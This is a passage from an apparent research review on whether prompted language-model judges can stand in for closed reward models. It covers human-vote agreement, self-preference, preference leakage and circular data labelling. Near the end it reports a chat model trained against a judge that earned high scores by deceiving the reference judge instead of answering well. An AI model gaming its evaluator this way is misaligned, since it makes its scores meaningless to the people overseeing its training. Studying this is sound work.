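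Frick and colleagues tested reward models on the same votes, and the best of them, Athene-RM-70B, scored 66.6%. GPT-4o predicts people's votes about equally well, but that doesn't show it would be a good stand-in for Athene. Based on these two rates alone, the two models could agree with each other on anywhere between 34% and 99% of the pairs. The true figure is unlikely to be near the bottom of that range, because a vote for an unpopular answer will often count as an error for both. Finding it would require comparing their choices directly.

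### Choosing answers and ranking models

GPT-4o did far better when Frick and colleagues used its verdicts to rank the 20 models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the human one, where 1 means an identical order. A judge can get a third of the individual votes wrong and still rank the models almost perfectly, because each model appears in about 1,600 comparisons and errors unrelated to which model wrote the answer mostly cancel out.

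With a different judging prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement on individual votes fell by two points, to 65.3%, but its rank correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.85. The second prompt probably introduced errors that consistently favoured some models, and such errors don't cancel out when votes are combined into a ranking.

People usually use leaderboards to rank models, so a correlation of 0.96 is good evidence that a judge can build one, but weak evidence that it can stand in for a closed reward model. Strong models tend to be better in many ways at once, so a judge could rank them correctly based on accuracy while badly misestimating how much people like flattery.

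Frick and colleagues also tested which measure matters for training. They used nine reward models to select preferred and rejected answers to 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a copy of the same small Llama model on each reward model's selections. Over six days, Arena visitors cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting chat models. A reward model's accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor of how much people liked the chat model trained with it, while its rank correlation had almost no predictive value. Nine reward models and one base model are too few to be conclusive, but the result makes sense because training depends on choices between individual answers.

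Even high individual accuracy can hide a bias on a single feature, such as GPT-4o's preference for flattery on Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs.

### Judges against the best trained reward models

The reward model that matched almost 80% of Arena votes comes from the Chinese company Skywork AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the combined verdict of a group of strong language models, including some that could search the web. The table also shows GPT-4o by itself.

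| Benchmark | Skywork's best | Group of judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 97.8 | 93.9 | 86.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 86.5 | 83.2 | 64.9 |
| PPE, Arena votes | 79.8 | 75.7 | 67.7 |
| PPE, correctness | 87.2 | 89.6 | 67.1 |
| RMB, helpfulness and harmlessness | 89.3 | 82.6 | 73.8 |
| RM-Bench, substance against style | 96.0 | 89.0 | 73.1 |
| JudgeBench, hard correctness | 83.4 | 87.8 | 59.8 |
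| Average | 88.6 | 86.0 | 70.4 |

The judges scored higher on both tests devoted to correctness and lower on the other five, which contain most of the subjective comparisons. Skywork reported these figures itself, and the 88.6 average is for an experimental version that it also trained on discarded pairs after reversing their labels. The standard version averaged 85.8, about the same as the judges. On Arena votes, it scored 77.3%, less than two points above them.

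Only the Arena row consists of ordinary users' votes. For RMB, GPT-4 rated the answers and people checked the results, and several of the other benchmarks label answers by whether they are correct. The averages are therefore a poor measure of agreement with people. Liu and colleagues recognised this and ran a separate test against human judgements held out of training. GPT-4o matched 74% of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72% and the standard Skywork model 81%. Skywork built both the reward model and the test, which may have helped its model.

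RewardBench 2 is the second hardest of the seven for GPT-4o, after JudgeBench, partly because of its format. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives models four answers on most questions, only one of which is right, so chance is 25%. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right in 93% of two-way comparisons would pick the right answer over three wrong ones only about 80% of the time. The standard Skywork model scored highest, at 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best general chat model, at 79.5%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%.

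Scores varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. On maths, Gemini scored 90% and Skywork 78%. On spotting answers that drift from the question, Gemini scored 81% and Skywork 98%. Neither did well at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", where Gemini scored 62% and Skywork 66%.

These labels also mostly record correctness, which Malik and colleagues chose deliberately because they regarded human preferences as more subjective. For factual questions, they counted an answer as accurate or inaccurate only if two language models independently agreed. A good score is evidence that a judge can recognise errors, but it doesn't show that the judge shares people's tastes.

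Malik and colleagues' training experiments also weaken the argument for stand-ins. They trained chat models with PPO against 17 reward models and found that reward models scoring anywhere from 50% to 69% on the benchmark gave similarly good results, as long as they came from the same family as the chat model and had been trained on similar prompts. A developer that cares about the finished chat model may therefore have little reason to replace a mediocre reward model. A judge could predict people's preferences better than the closed reward model does, and therefore be wrong about how the reward model scores responses.

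### Correctness and taste

Judges have improved much faster at recognising correct answers than at predicting votes. The group of judges in the Skywork study beat GPT-4o by 28 points on JudgeBench and 22 on PPE's correctness test, but by only 8 at predicting Arena votes. Combining the judges' verdicts probably explains little of this, since combining verdicts added only about one point in Frick and colleagues' study.

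*JudgeBench* (2024) pairs a right answer with a wrong one on difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. GPT-4o scored 57% overall and 51% on knowledge, which is barely better than guessing, even though it was prompted to write its own answer first. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 86% across the four subjects when set to reason at length.

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could solve some school maths problems by itself but accepted wrong answers to them when grading. It failed in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt, but in only 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem separately first and added its solution to the judging prompt. A model that reasons at length can do this checking itself. Taste can't be checked this way, because no calculation shows which of two friendly emails people will prefer.

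Liu and colleagues compared judges with people by taking pairs that their annotators had already labelled, dividing them into objective and subjective ones, and relabelling them by different methods. The table gives each method's agreement with the original labels.

| Method | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |

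The judges were 6 points behind people on objective pairs and 13 behind on subjective ones. Combining the language models with human curation raised the agreement rates to 87% and 77%. Adding similar examples with human labels to the prompt raised them to 93% and 84%, which suggests the judges had been missing some of what these particular annotators wanted.

The subjective figures may well be higher than the agreement to expect in ordinary use. The annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better, and they prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs. They could also consult language models while making the original labels, which probably brought those labels closer to the judges' verdicts.

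The judges in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have probably improved on the correctness tests, but similar gains in agreement with human votes are less likely, because disagreement among people limits how high those scores can go.

### Whose choices the labels record

"Agreement with people" means something different in each of these studies. The MT-Bench voters were mostly graduate students comparing answers to questions the researchers had written. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, and just over half of the questions in PPE are in English. Skywork employed fewer than 20 annotators, who followed guidelines for each pair. Language models drafted the guidelines and the annotators corrected them.

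An outside annotator may also want something different from the user, so a judge that agreed perfectly with outside annotators could still be wrong about what the user wants. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Echo-N1* when they trained a companion chatbot to be empathetic. They point out that a reply can seem natural to an expressive user and intrusive to a more guarded one, and that annotators would tend to judge it by their own preferences. They therefore had a language model infer what the user wanted and asked the conversation's original annotator to check the result.

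The same project trained another reward model to tell whether a person or a machine had written a message. Its training labels record who wrote each message, not which messages people preferred. A judge could predict which replies people like without being able to tell which ones a person wrote, so a low score on this task wouldn't show that it misjudges people's preferences.

Closed reward models learn from other groups of people. Sodhi and colleagues found that two of OpenAI's reward models, one for general users and one for experts, seemed to reward quite different things. A judge's agreement with Arena voters may be a fair guide to how well it matches the general-user model but a poor guide to how well it matches the expert model.

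Liu and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the source of the labels matters. They trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets. The two trained on Arena votes were the best at predicting the Arena votes in PPE, at 69% and 67%, even though their average scores across the seven benchmarks were among the lower ones. Part of their advantage may come from training on similar questions and answers rather than from learning what Arena voters like.

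The reward model at the other extreme was trained on the harmlessness and red-teaming parts of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. (Red-teaming means trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour.) It picked the Arena voter's choice only 42% of the time, worse than chance. It was trained to reward harmlessness, while Arena voters mostly want a useful answer.

Suppose a developer used a reward model like this one for safety, and a researcher used GPT-4o as the stand-in. GPT-4o matches 68% of the same votes, so the two could agree on anywhere from 10% to 74% of the pairs. A judge that predicted Arena voters perfectly would agree with this reward model on 42%, which is worse than guessing. This is an extreme case because developers don't train chat models on harmlessness alone, but they may well use a separate reward model for it. If a judge predicts ordinary users well, that could be a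 reason to trust the judge less as a stand-in for that reward model.

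## Circularity when the judge's family produced the data

Agreement between a prompted judge and a reward model is weak evidence if the judge or a related model helped produce the underlying answers or labels. This happens often, because chat models are the cheapest source of answers, rewrites and labels. The table shows four ways it can happen and the conclusion each undermines.

| What the judge's family did | Conclusion this undermines |
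|---|---|
| Wrote some of the answers under comparison | Those answers are better, or have features that a closed reward model favours |
| Rewrote answers into counterfactual pairs | The judge's skew measures its preference for the feature |
| Labelled the comparisons used to train an open reward model | The judge and the reward model confirm each other |
| Wrote training data for the chat model under study | The chat model writes better answers, or its developer rewards the same things as the judge's developer |

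### Judges that compare their own answers

The simplest problem is self-preference, where a judge picks its own answers too often. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng as evidence that judges can recognise their own answers and favour them as a result.

A judge that usually picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because they may be better. Human votes seem to offer a way to separate quality from familiarity. Li and colleagues use them in a measure called Error Bias, which compares two kinds of mistake:

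$$P(\text{judge picks target} \mid \text{people pick other}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people pick target}).$$

With GPT-4 as the target model, the Error Bias was 17.8 points. This doesn't by itself show favouritism, because a perfect judge could score even higher. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better on 80 of 100 pairs, and 15% of human votes are mistakes. People vote for GPT-4's answer on 71 pairs and for the other answer on 29. A judge that always picks the better answer would choose GPT-4's on 12 of those 29 pairs (41%) and the other answer on 3 of the 71 (4%), giving it an Error Bias of 37 points.

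The paper's main text and appendix also describe the pairs differently. In the main text, one answer in each pair comes from a model trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. In the appendix, the other answer comes from GPT-4. If the appendix is right, the 17.8 points would measure ordinary self-preference.

Self-preference can mislead a researcher who uses a judge as a stand-in. If GPT's answers contain more headings than Claude's and GPT, as the judge, picks its own answers, the researcher might conclude that OpenAI's reward model favours headings. Leaving the judge's own answers out of the comparison removes this problem, but other models may have learned to write like the judge.

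### Preference leakage

A chat model trained on GPT-4o's answers will write somewhat like GPT-4o, and may get better marks from GPT-4o than it deserves. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They call the model that writes the training data the generator and the model that learns from it the student. The generator and the judge can be related in three ways:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developer fine-tuned the other model or trained on its outputs.
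- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and probably share much of their design and pretraining data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, producing three students per base model. They started from the pretrained versions because the instruction-tuned ones might already have learned from another company's model. The students then answered two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805), and each of the three models that wrote the training answers judged the students against one another.

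Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A(i,j)$ be the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i) - A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j) - A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right].$$

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. The average of these two rates is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it in relative terms. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

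There is a simpler way to read this. If the two students' win rates add up to 100%, as they do here, let $d$ be the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, and $m$ their average. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{d}{4m(1-m)},$$

which equals $d$ when the students are evenly matched and is larger otherwise. In the example, the judges differ by 18.3 points, almost exactly the score.

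This design controls for quality much better than Error Bias does. Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't by itself make the judges disagree. These are the scores for each pair of models.

| Generators and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
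| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The score shows that each judge rates its own student higher than the other judge does, but not which judge is biased. In the worked example, the fair win rate for GPT-4o's student could be 55%, 37% or something in between. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Compared with the majority vote, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

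A score near zero is also ambiguous, because the score measures only the difference between the two judges. GPT-4o and Llama may both have judged each other's students fairly, or they may be equally biased towards the same style.

### How far the leakage spreads

Li and colleagues used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini to test the other kinds of relatedness. For inheritance, they had each student write new answers and trained a fresh copy of Mistral on them, so the new student learned from GPT-4o or Gemini only indirectly. For the family test, they kept the original students and replaced the judges with other GPT and Gemini models.

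| Relation between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges) | 8.9% |
| Same family (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges) | 2.8% |

Most of the leakage remained after the extra generation. This matters because a developer can train on a public dataset without knowing which model's style it carries.

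The drop to 2.8% with the older judges probably overstates how quickly the problem fades within a family, because older judges also tend to be noisier. Two judges that chose at random would score zero however closely they were related to the generators.

The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% in an experiment where GPT-4o or Gemini only chose between pairs of existing answers. The researchers first fine-tuned the students on human-written examples, then trained them on these choices with DPO. When they did no training and put four of a generator's answers in the prompt, the score was −2.7%. So a judge's labels seem to pass on much less of its style than its writing does, although this is one comparison with one set of training settings.

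Adding human-written data helps in proportion to the amount. The researchers replaced 30% to 90% of the synthetic training data with either human-written examples or answers from various other models. The score rose with the share of data that came from the judge, with no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared.

### Why leakage is hard to detect

Leakage might depend on recognition, as Panickssery and colleagues suggest self-preference does. Li and colleagues tested whether judges could recognise their students' writing. When the judges saw one answer at a time, they were between 41% and 53% accurate. When they saw two, GPT-4o scored 52%, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%. The researchers describe this as close to guessing, though Llama's score is far enough below 50% to suggest that it consistently picked the wrong student.

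A small text classifier identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The answers carried traces of the generator, and the judges' verdicts shifted with those traces even though the judges couldn't identify the source. Removing model names from the answers therefore isn't enough to prevent this. Telling the judge to be impartial didn't help either, as Error Bias went from 17.8 to 18.3 points.

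An outsider also can't easily draw up a list of students to exclude, because developers rarely disclose which models' outputs they trained on.

The leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths, and larger on writing and programming. Researchers can check a maths answer without a judge, so they most need to know what a reward model favours on writing and programming.

The evidence from real leaderboards is much weaker. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 Preview as its judge, ranked GPT-4 Preview one place higher than human voters did on LMArena. It ranked three Vicuna models, which learned from GPT output, an average of 1.33 places higher. These differences are small and cover only four models, and the two leaderboards differ in many other ways, although Li and colleagues call the impact substantial.

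When a prompted model stands in for a closed reward model, the main danger is mistaking a shared source of training data for a shared reward. Suppose GPT rates another company's chat model highly, and a researcher concludes that the two companies' reward models favour similar answers. The other company may have fine-tuned its chat model on GPT's answers, and its reward model may have had little effect on the rating.

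### Counterfactual pairs written by the judge

Self-preference mostly cancels when one model rewrites both versions of a counterfactual pair. But one version may still be closer to the way that model normally writes. If GPT-4o's usual style is mildly flattering, GPT-4o as judge might pick the flattering version because it is more familiar, and the skew would then reflect both familiarity and any preference for flattery.

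Bharadwaj and colleagues' study has this weakness, since GPT-4o wrote the answers, rewrote them and served as one of the judges. But GPT-4o's familiarity with its own writing is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Gemini and Claude hadn't rewritten anything and picked the flattering version about as often. Familiarity could be the full explanation only if GPT-4o's style were as familiar to them as it is to GPT-4o.

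Rewriting can also reduce leakage. Li and colleagues had Qwen 3, which was not from any of the judges' families, rewrite the students' answers to remove traces of style, format or wording while keeping the content. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge in this experiment because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

| | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 17.5% | 18.8% |
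| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

The researchers conclude that style and format matter most and that wording matters very little. This fits the Llama and Gemini results, but in the other comparison, removing the wording reduced the score by more than a third. Any rewrite by Qwen may make two answers more alike, regardless of what Qwen was told to remove. Even the best rewrite left about half of the leakage.

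A researcher can do better by using several rewriters and checking whether each judge favours its own. For example, suppose the two judges pick the flattering version at these rates:

| | Pairs rewritten by GPT | Pairs rewritten by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT as judge | 80% | 70% |
| Claude as judge | 68% | 78% |

Each judge's skew is 10 points higher on its own family's pairs. A rewriter that flatters more heavily can't explain this, since it would raise both judges' skews on its pairs. Averaged over the rewriters, the skews are 75% and 73%, so both judges would still favour flattery. With only one rewriter, a researcher would have found a 12-point difference between GPT and Claude in one direction or an 8-point difference in the other, depending on the rewriter.

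Having people write both versions of an answer would remove the direct connection to any model family, but they may find it hard to change the amount of flattery without changing anything else. The two versions also might not be equally familiar to the judge. Chat models use a lot of lists, so a version with lists resembles their usual output even if a person wrote it. In this case, it may not be useful to distinguish a judge's familiarity with lists from its preference for them.

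### Reward models also favour familiar answers

Malik and colleagues found something similar in reward models, which don't write answers. They scored eight chat models' answers to 977 prompts with reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen. Raw scores aren't comparable between reward models, so the researchers ranked the eight answers to each prompt and averaged the ranks.

Reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's answers higher than the other reward models did, and the Llama and Tülu groups likewise ranked their own family's answers higher. The effect was small but statistically significant. As with the leakage score, this comparison doesn't require knowing which answers are better, because all the reward models ranked the same answers.

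Part of the lean came from the training data. Reward models trained on the Tülu preference data ranked Tülu's answers higher than reward models trained on a different dataset did. This is unsurprising because the Tülu data includes answers from an earlier Tülu model, and the developers used the same data to train a later one. But the lean towards the base model remained when the researchers looked at each training dataset separately.

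If this also happens with closed models, a reward model built on GPT would slightly favor GPT's answers, and GPT would probably favor them too when used as a judge. This would be another shared preference that didn't come from RLHF.

Malik and colleagues responded by including answers from many models in RewardBench 2. This prevents the benchmark from giving a large advantage to reward models from one family, but it doesn't remove the bias. A family whose answers appear more often may still benefit.

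### Who labelled the open preference data

Researchers sometimes check a prompted judge's result against an open reward model, treating the two as separate sources. Checking that they are separate requires knowing who produced the reward model's training data.

The Tülu preference data contains about 270,000 pairs of answers from a wide range of models, and GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair. A reward model trained on this data is largely a model of GPT-4o's choices.

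For Skywork-Reward-V2, which did best on the benchmarks described earlier, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of them, a language model wrote the prompt, at least one of the answers, or both. All the pairs that originally had human labels went into the early stages of the project, which used fewer than 1.1 million pairs in total, so people supplied the original labels for less than 3% of the collection.

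Skywork's own annotators added 2,000 to 3,000 human judgements a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, which is not many on this scale.

Language models did much of the remaining work. In the first stage, a group of them labelled pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. A reward model trained on those labels then helped filter the rest of the collection. If its preference matched a pair's existing label, the pair could stay unchanged. Otherwise, the language models decided. The group included GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, as well as several open models.

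Liu and colleagues don't say what share of the pairs GPT models wrote or labelled, so we can't put a single figure on OpenAI's influence. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models all contributed labels to what was then the leading open reward model.

One of their experiments suggests that relabelling such data with language models adds little. Starting from a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked set, they added more pairs and compared ways of filtering them. Filtering by language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. The researchers suggest that their judges may not have been good enough. Another possible reason is that language models had already labelled much of the data, so a second round mostly repeated the first.

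Using several open reward models doesn't necessarily help either. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench leaderboard used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. A result that holds for ten of these models may amount to only two or three independent results.

### What agreement should look like

Two judges with independent errors should disagree fairly often. If each matches the human choice on 75% of pairs, excluding ties, both match it on 56.25% and both miss it on 6.25%, so they agree with each other on 62.5%.

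Now suppose a researcher finds that a GPT judge and an open reward model each match people on 75% of pairs but agree with each other on 90%. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their error rates and $s$ is the share of pairs on which both are wrong, their agreement rate is

$$1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2s.$$

If both error rates are 25% and the agreement rate is 90%, then $s$ is 20%. When one of them is wrong, the other is also wrong 80% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors were independent.

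If GPT-4o labelled the reward model's training data, we should expect the two to agree, because the reward model learned to predict GPT-4o's choices, including the mistaken ones. If both favour long answers, the researcher has observed GPT-4o's preference twice.

But shared errors don't prove that the labels are responsible. A judge and a reward model that both always pick the more popular answer will also share all their errors, because they will be marked wrong only on pairs where the label came from a minority vote. Collecting several votes per pair and comparing both models with the majority would remove most of this effect.

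It would also help to have a control judge that agrees with people as often as the GPT judge does but comes from a family that had no part in the labelling. If the reward model agrees with GPT on 90% of pairs and with the control on 78%, the 12-point difference is a rough estimate of how much the labels matter. Such a control would be hard to find for Skywork's reward models, because models from most of the leading families helped label the data.

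This circularity weakens one of the better results for prompted judges. In Wang, Du and colleagues' study, two of Google's Gemma judges agreed with a pair of Skywork reward models on about 85% of ordinary comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro had helped to label the Skywork data, so part of that agreement may be between Google's own models. Agreement could be lower with a closed reward model trained mostly on private human comparisons, which would have no such connection, and higher with one whose developer used a prompted model from the judge's family to label its comparisons.

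A judge can still disagree with a reward model whose training data its family helped label. Claude models also labelled some of the Skywork data, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the triple-spaced answers that a Skywork reward model scored highly. Labels can only teach a reward model preferences about features that vary in the labelled pairs, and triple spacing is probably too rare there to be learned.

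The same circularity affects benchmarks. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Malik and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate of four answers and discarded the questions on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73% on the remaining questions when tested as a judge, even though it had already picked the accepted answer to each one. The different testing prompt may be part of the reason.

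Discarding the disagreements also removes the questions on which GPT and Claude differ, so judges from different families probably look more alike on the benchmark than they are.

### Judges from different families

The standard precaution is to have one model family write the material and another judge it, but this separation can be hard to maintain. In *CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well chat models switch between Chinese and English in fiction, both judges came from families that had helped prepare the test. GPT-5.6 Sol turned records of bilingual conversations into story outlines and then into writing prompts, and a DeepSeek model checked the outlines. Twelve chat models wrote the stories, which GPT-5.6 Sol and another DeepSeek model then judged.

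Writing the prompts is a less direct influence than writing the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol might, for example, tend to set tasks that suit models trained like itself and then reward stories that handle those tasks as it would. Two people checked that each prompt was clear and faithful to its source, and 807 of the 855 passed, but these checks might not reveal this kind of advantage.

The researchers also hid the writers' identities from the judges, but Li and colleagues found that a judge can favour a related student model without knowing who wrote the text.

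Two judges are more useful because they make a difference between the families measurable. If GPT-5.6 Sol gives a GPT model 16 out of 20 and a DeepSeek model 14, while the DeepSeek judge gives both 15, each model's score differs by one point between the judges. That difference could leave the ranking unchanged if every other model is far enough behind. This would reassure someone using a leaderboard, but not a researcher who treats the size of a judge's preference as an estimate of what a reward model favours.

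Comparing two model families can reveal only the biases on which they differ. If developers train on one another's outputs, directly or through public datasets, GPT, Claude and Gemini may come to prefer the same style. Their judgements would then agree, their leakage scores would be close to zero, and changing the writer or the judge would make little difference. The three judges' shared preference for flattery may have spread from one company's models to the others, or three reward models may separately favour flattery, and the verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which.

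Human votes can reveal a bias that all the judges share, but they can't show what a closed reward model scores highly. In Li and colleagues' tests, the most effective correction estimated the judge's bias from similar human-labelled examples and adjusted its verdicts accordingly. It reduced Error Bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points, though part of the reduction may have come from moving the verdicts towards mistaken votes. Liu and colleagues estimate that their annotations cost 10 to 70 cents a pair, so checking 1,000 counterfactual pairs at those rates would cost \$100 to \$700.

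## Which claims a prompted judge can support, and how to test them

If GPT picks the more flattering answer in 80% of counterfactual pairs, that result supports the claim that GPT favours flattery, but not the claims that people do, that OpenAI's reward model does, or that OpenAI's training will make its chat models more flattering.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "This judge prefers X" | The judge's verdicts, in both orders and with more than one prompt |
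| "People prefer X" | Choices made by people from the population in question |
| "The closed reward model prefers X" | That reward model's own scores or choices |
| "Training will push models towards X" | A training run, or answers from before and after one |

The first claim can be useful by itself, because many leaderboards rely on prompted judges and some developers train on their verdicts. But it applies only to one version of the judge and one kind of prompt. Evidence for one claim also doesn't support the next. People may like a feature that a reward model penalises, and a reward model may give high scores to a feature, such as triple spacing, that the chat model never produces and so never learns.

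### From a preference to a trained habit

Two studies from 2026 trained models against judges, and both found that a judge's performance on fixed comparisons was a poor guide to how well it worked as a reward.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a reference judge of creative writing, with 32 billion parameters, on votes between pairs of Reddit stories. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its labels on more pairs to train smaller judges, some of which gave only a verdict while others reasoned first. The judges that reasoned matched the reference more often at every size.

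The researchers then trained chat models with these judges. Each chat model wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and DPO updated the chat model before it wrote more. In seven of eight matched settings, the chat model trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference. In a separate experiment, training with a reasoning judge that agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs produced a better-rated chat model than training with a later version of the same judge that agreed on 82.3%.

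One possible reason is that the fixed test used stories written by people, whereas in training the judge compared stories written by the chat model, which changed as it learned. The experiments don't isolate this cause, but they do show a kind of repetition that a judge can't detect when it sees only two stories at a time. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of the chat model trained with a verdict-only judge began with the same line.

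The reference judge also gave only verdicts, so it may have shared some preferences with the smaller verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the verdict-only side's story in just 42. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The study is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes a judge worse to train against, or that people would prefer the verdict-only side's stories. It is better evidence that accuracy doesn't predict the result of training, because the same reference judge measured both.

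In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a wider range of requests, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference. They measured each judge's agreement with the reference using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 0.88 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 0.86. Chat models trained against the larger judge got high scores from that judge but poor ones from the reference, a clear case of over-optimisation. A Llama model trained against the smaller judge scored very well with the reference.

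However, when the researchers read the Llama model's answers, they found that it had earned its scores by deceiving the reference rather than answering well. The same approach worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this small model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. So approval from a second, stronger judge doesn't show that training has gone well either.

Liu, Yu and colleagues' successful judges had first learned to imitate the reference's written reasoning, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. Raychev and colleagues skipped that step. When Liu, Yu and colleagues also skipped it, their 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement fell only from 0.86 to 0.85, but training against it led to over-optimisation.

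This doesn't necessarily conflict with Frick and colleagues' earlier finding that accuracy on individual votes predicted how much people liked the trained chat model. Their chat models learned from a fixed set of answers that each reward model had selected once, so they couldn't drift towards new kinds of answers that the reward model would misjudge.

A claim about what training will do therefore needs a training run. An outsider could train an open chat model on GPT's verdicts, train a second copy on random choices, and count how often each flatters the user before and after training. This would show how training on GPT's verdicts changes the model's flattery. It would predict the effect of OpenAI's training only if OpenAI's reward model made similar choices and OpenAI trained in a similar way.

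### A study design

For the other three claims, a researcher can learn a good deal without training anything. A study of flattery might go as follows.

1. Name the target before collecting any verdicts. "The reward model OpenAI uses for general users" and "adults in the United States who use chat models" are both specific enough, but "human preferences" isn't. The researcher should also write down what result would count against the claim.

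2. Write a neutral prompt and at least one variant. The neutral prompt asks which answer is better and doesn't mention flattery, length or style. One useful variant asks which answer most users would prefer, because a judge's own verdict may differ from its prediction of other people's. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that changes to a rubric can shift a judge's verdicts on new data while its agreement on a benchmark holds steady, so the researcher should compare the prompts on the study's own pairs. If the judge picks the flattering answer 80% of the time with one prompt and 60% with the other, the study should report both figures.

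3. Run each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge picks the flattering answer both times in 65% of pairs and the plain one both times in 15%, and changes its verdict in the other 20%. Counting each changed verdict as half a vote for each answer gives a skew of 75%. Dropping those pairs would raise it to 81% and hide how often the judge had no stable preference.

4. Use judges from several developers, and have more than one model family write the pairs, to make preference leakage easier to detect.

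5. Add open reward models with different training data. The spread of results across the open models gives a rough idea of how much reward models can differ on this feature.

6. Collect human labels on a random subset of the pairs, ideally from at least three people per pair. The researcher should choose the subset without looking at the judges' verdicts. Labelling only the pairs on which judges disagree is a good way to find faults, but it gives a biased estimate of how often people prefer flattery.

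A study like this can support the first two claims. It leaves the third open, because OpenAI's reward model could resemble the judges, the open reward models or neither.

### The alternative annotator test

An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a judge is good enough to replace human annotators, because people also disagree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the judge with individual annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

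The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge or that person agrees more with the others. Suppose two people choose answer A, a third chooses B, and the judge chooses A. When the third person is left out, the judge agrees with both of the others and the third person agrees with neither, so the judge does better. When one of the first two is left out, the judge and that person each agree with one of the remaining two, so they tie.

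Let $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person left out, and $\rho_{\text{person}}$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts towards both. The judge beats that person if the data show, at the chosen significance level, that

$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon.$$

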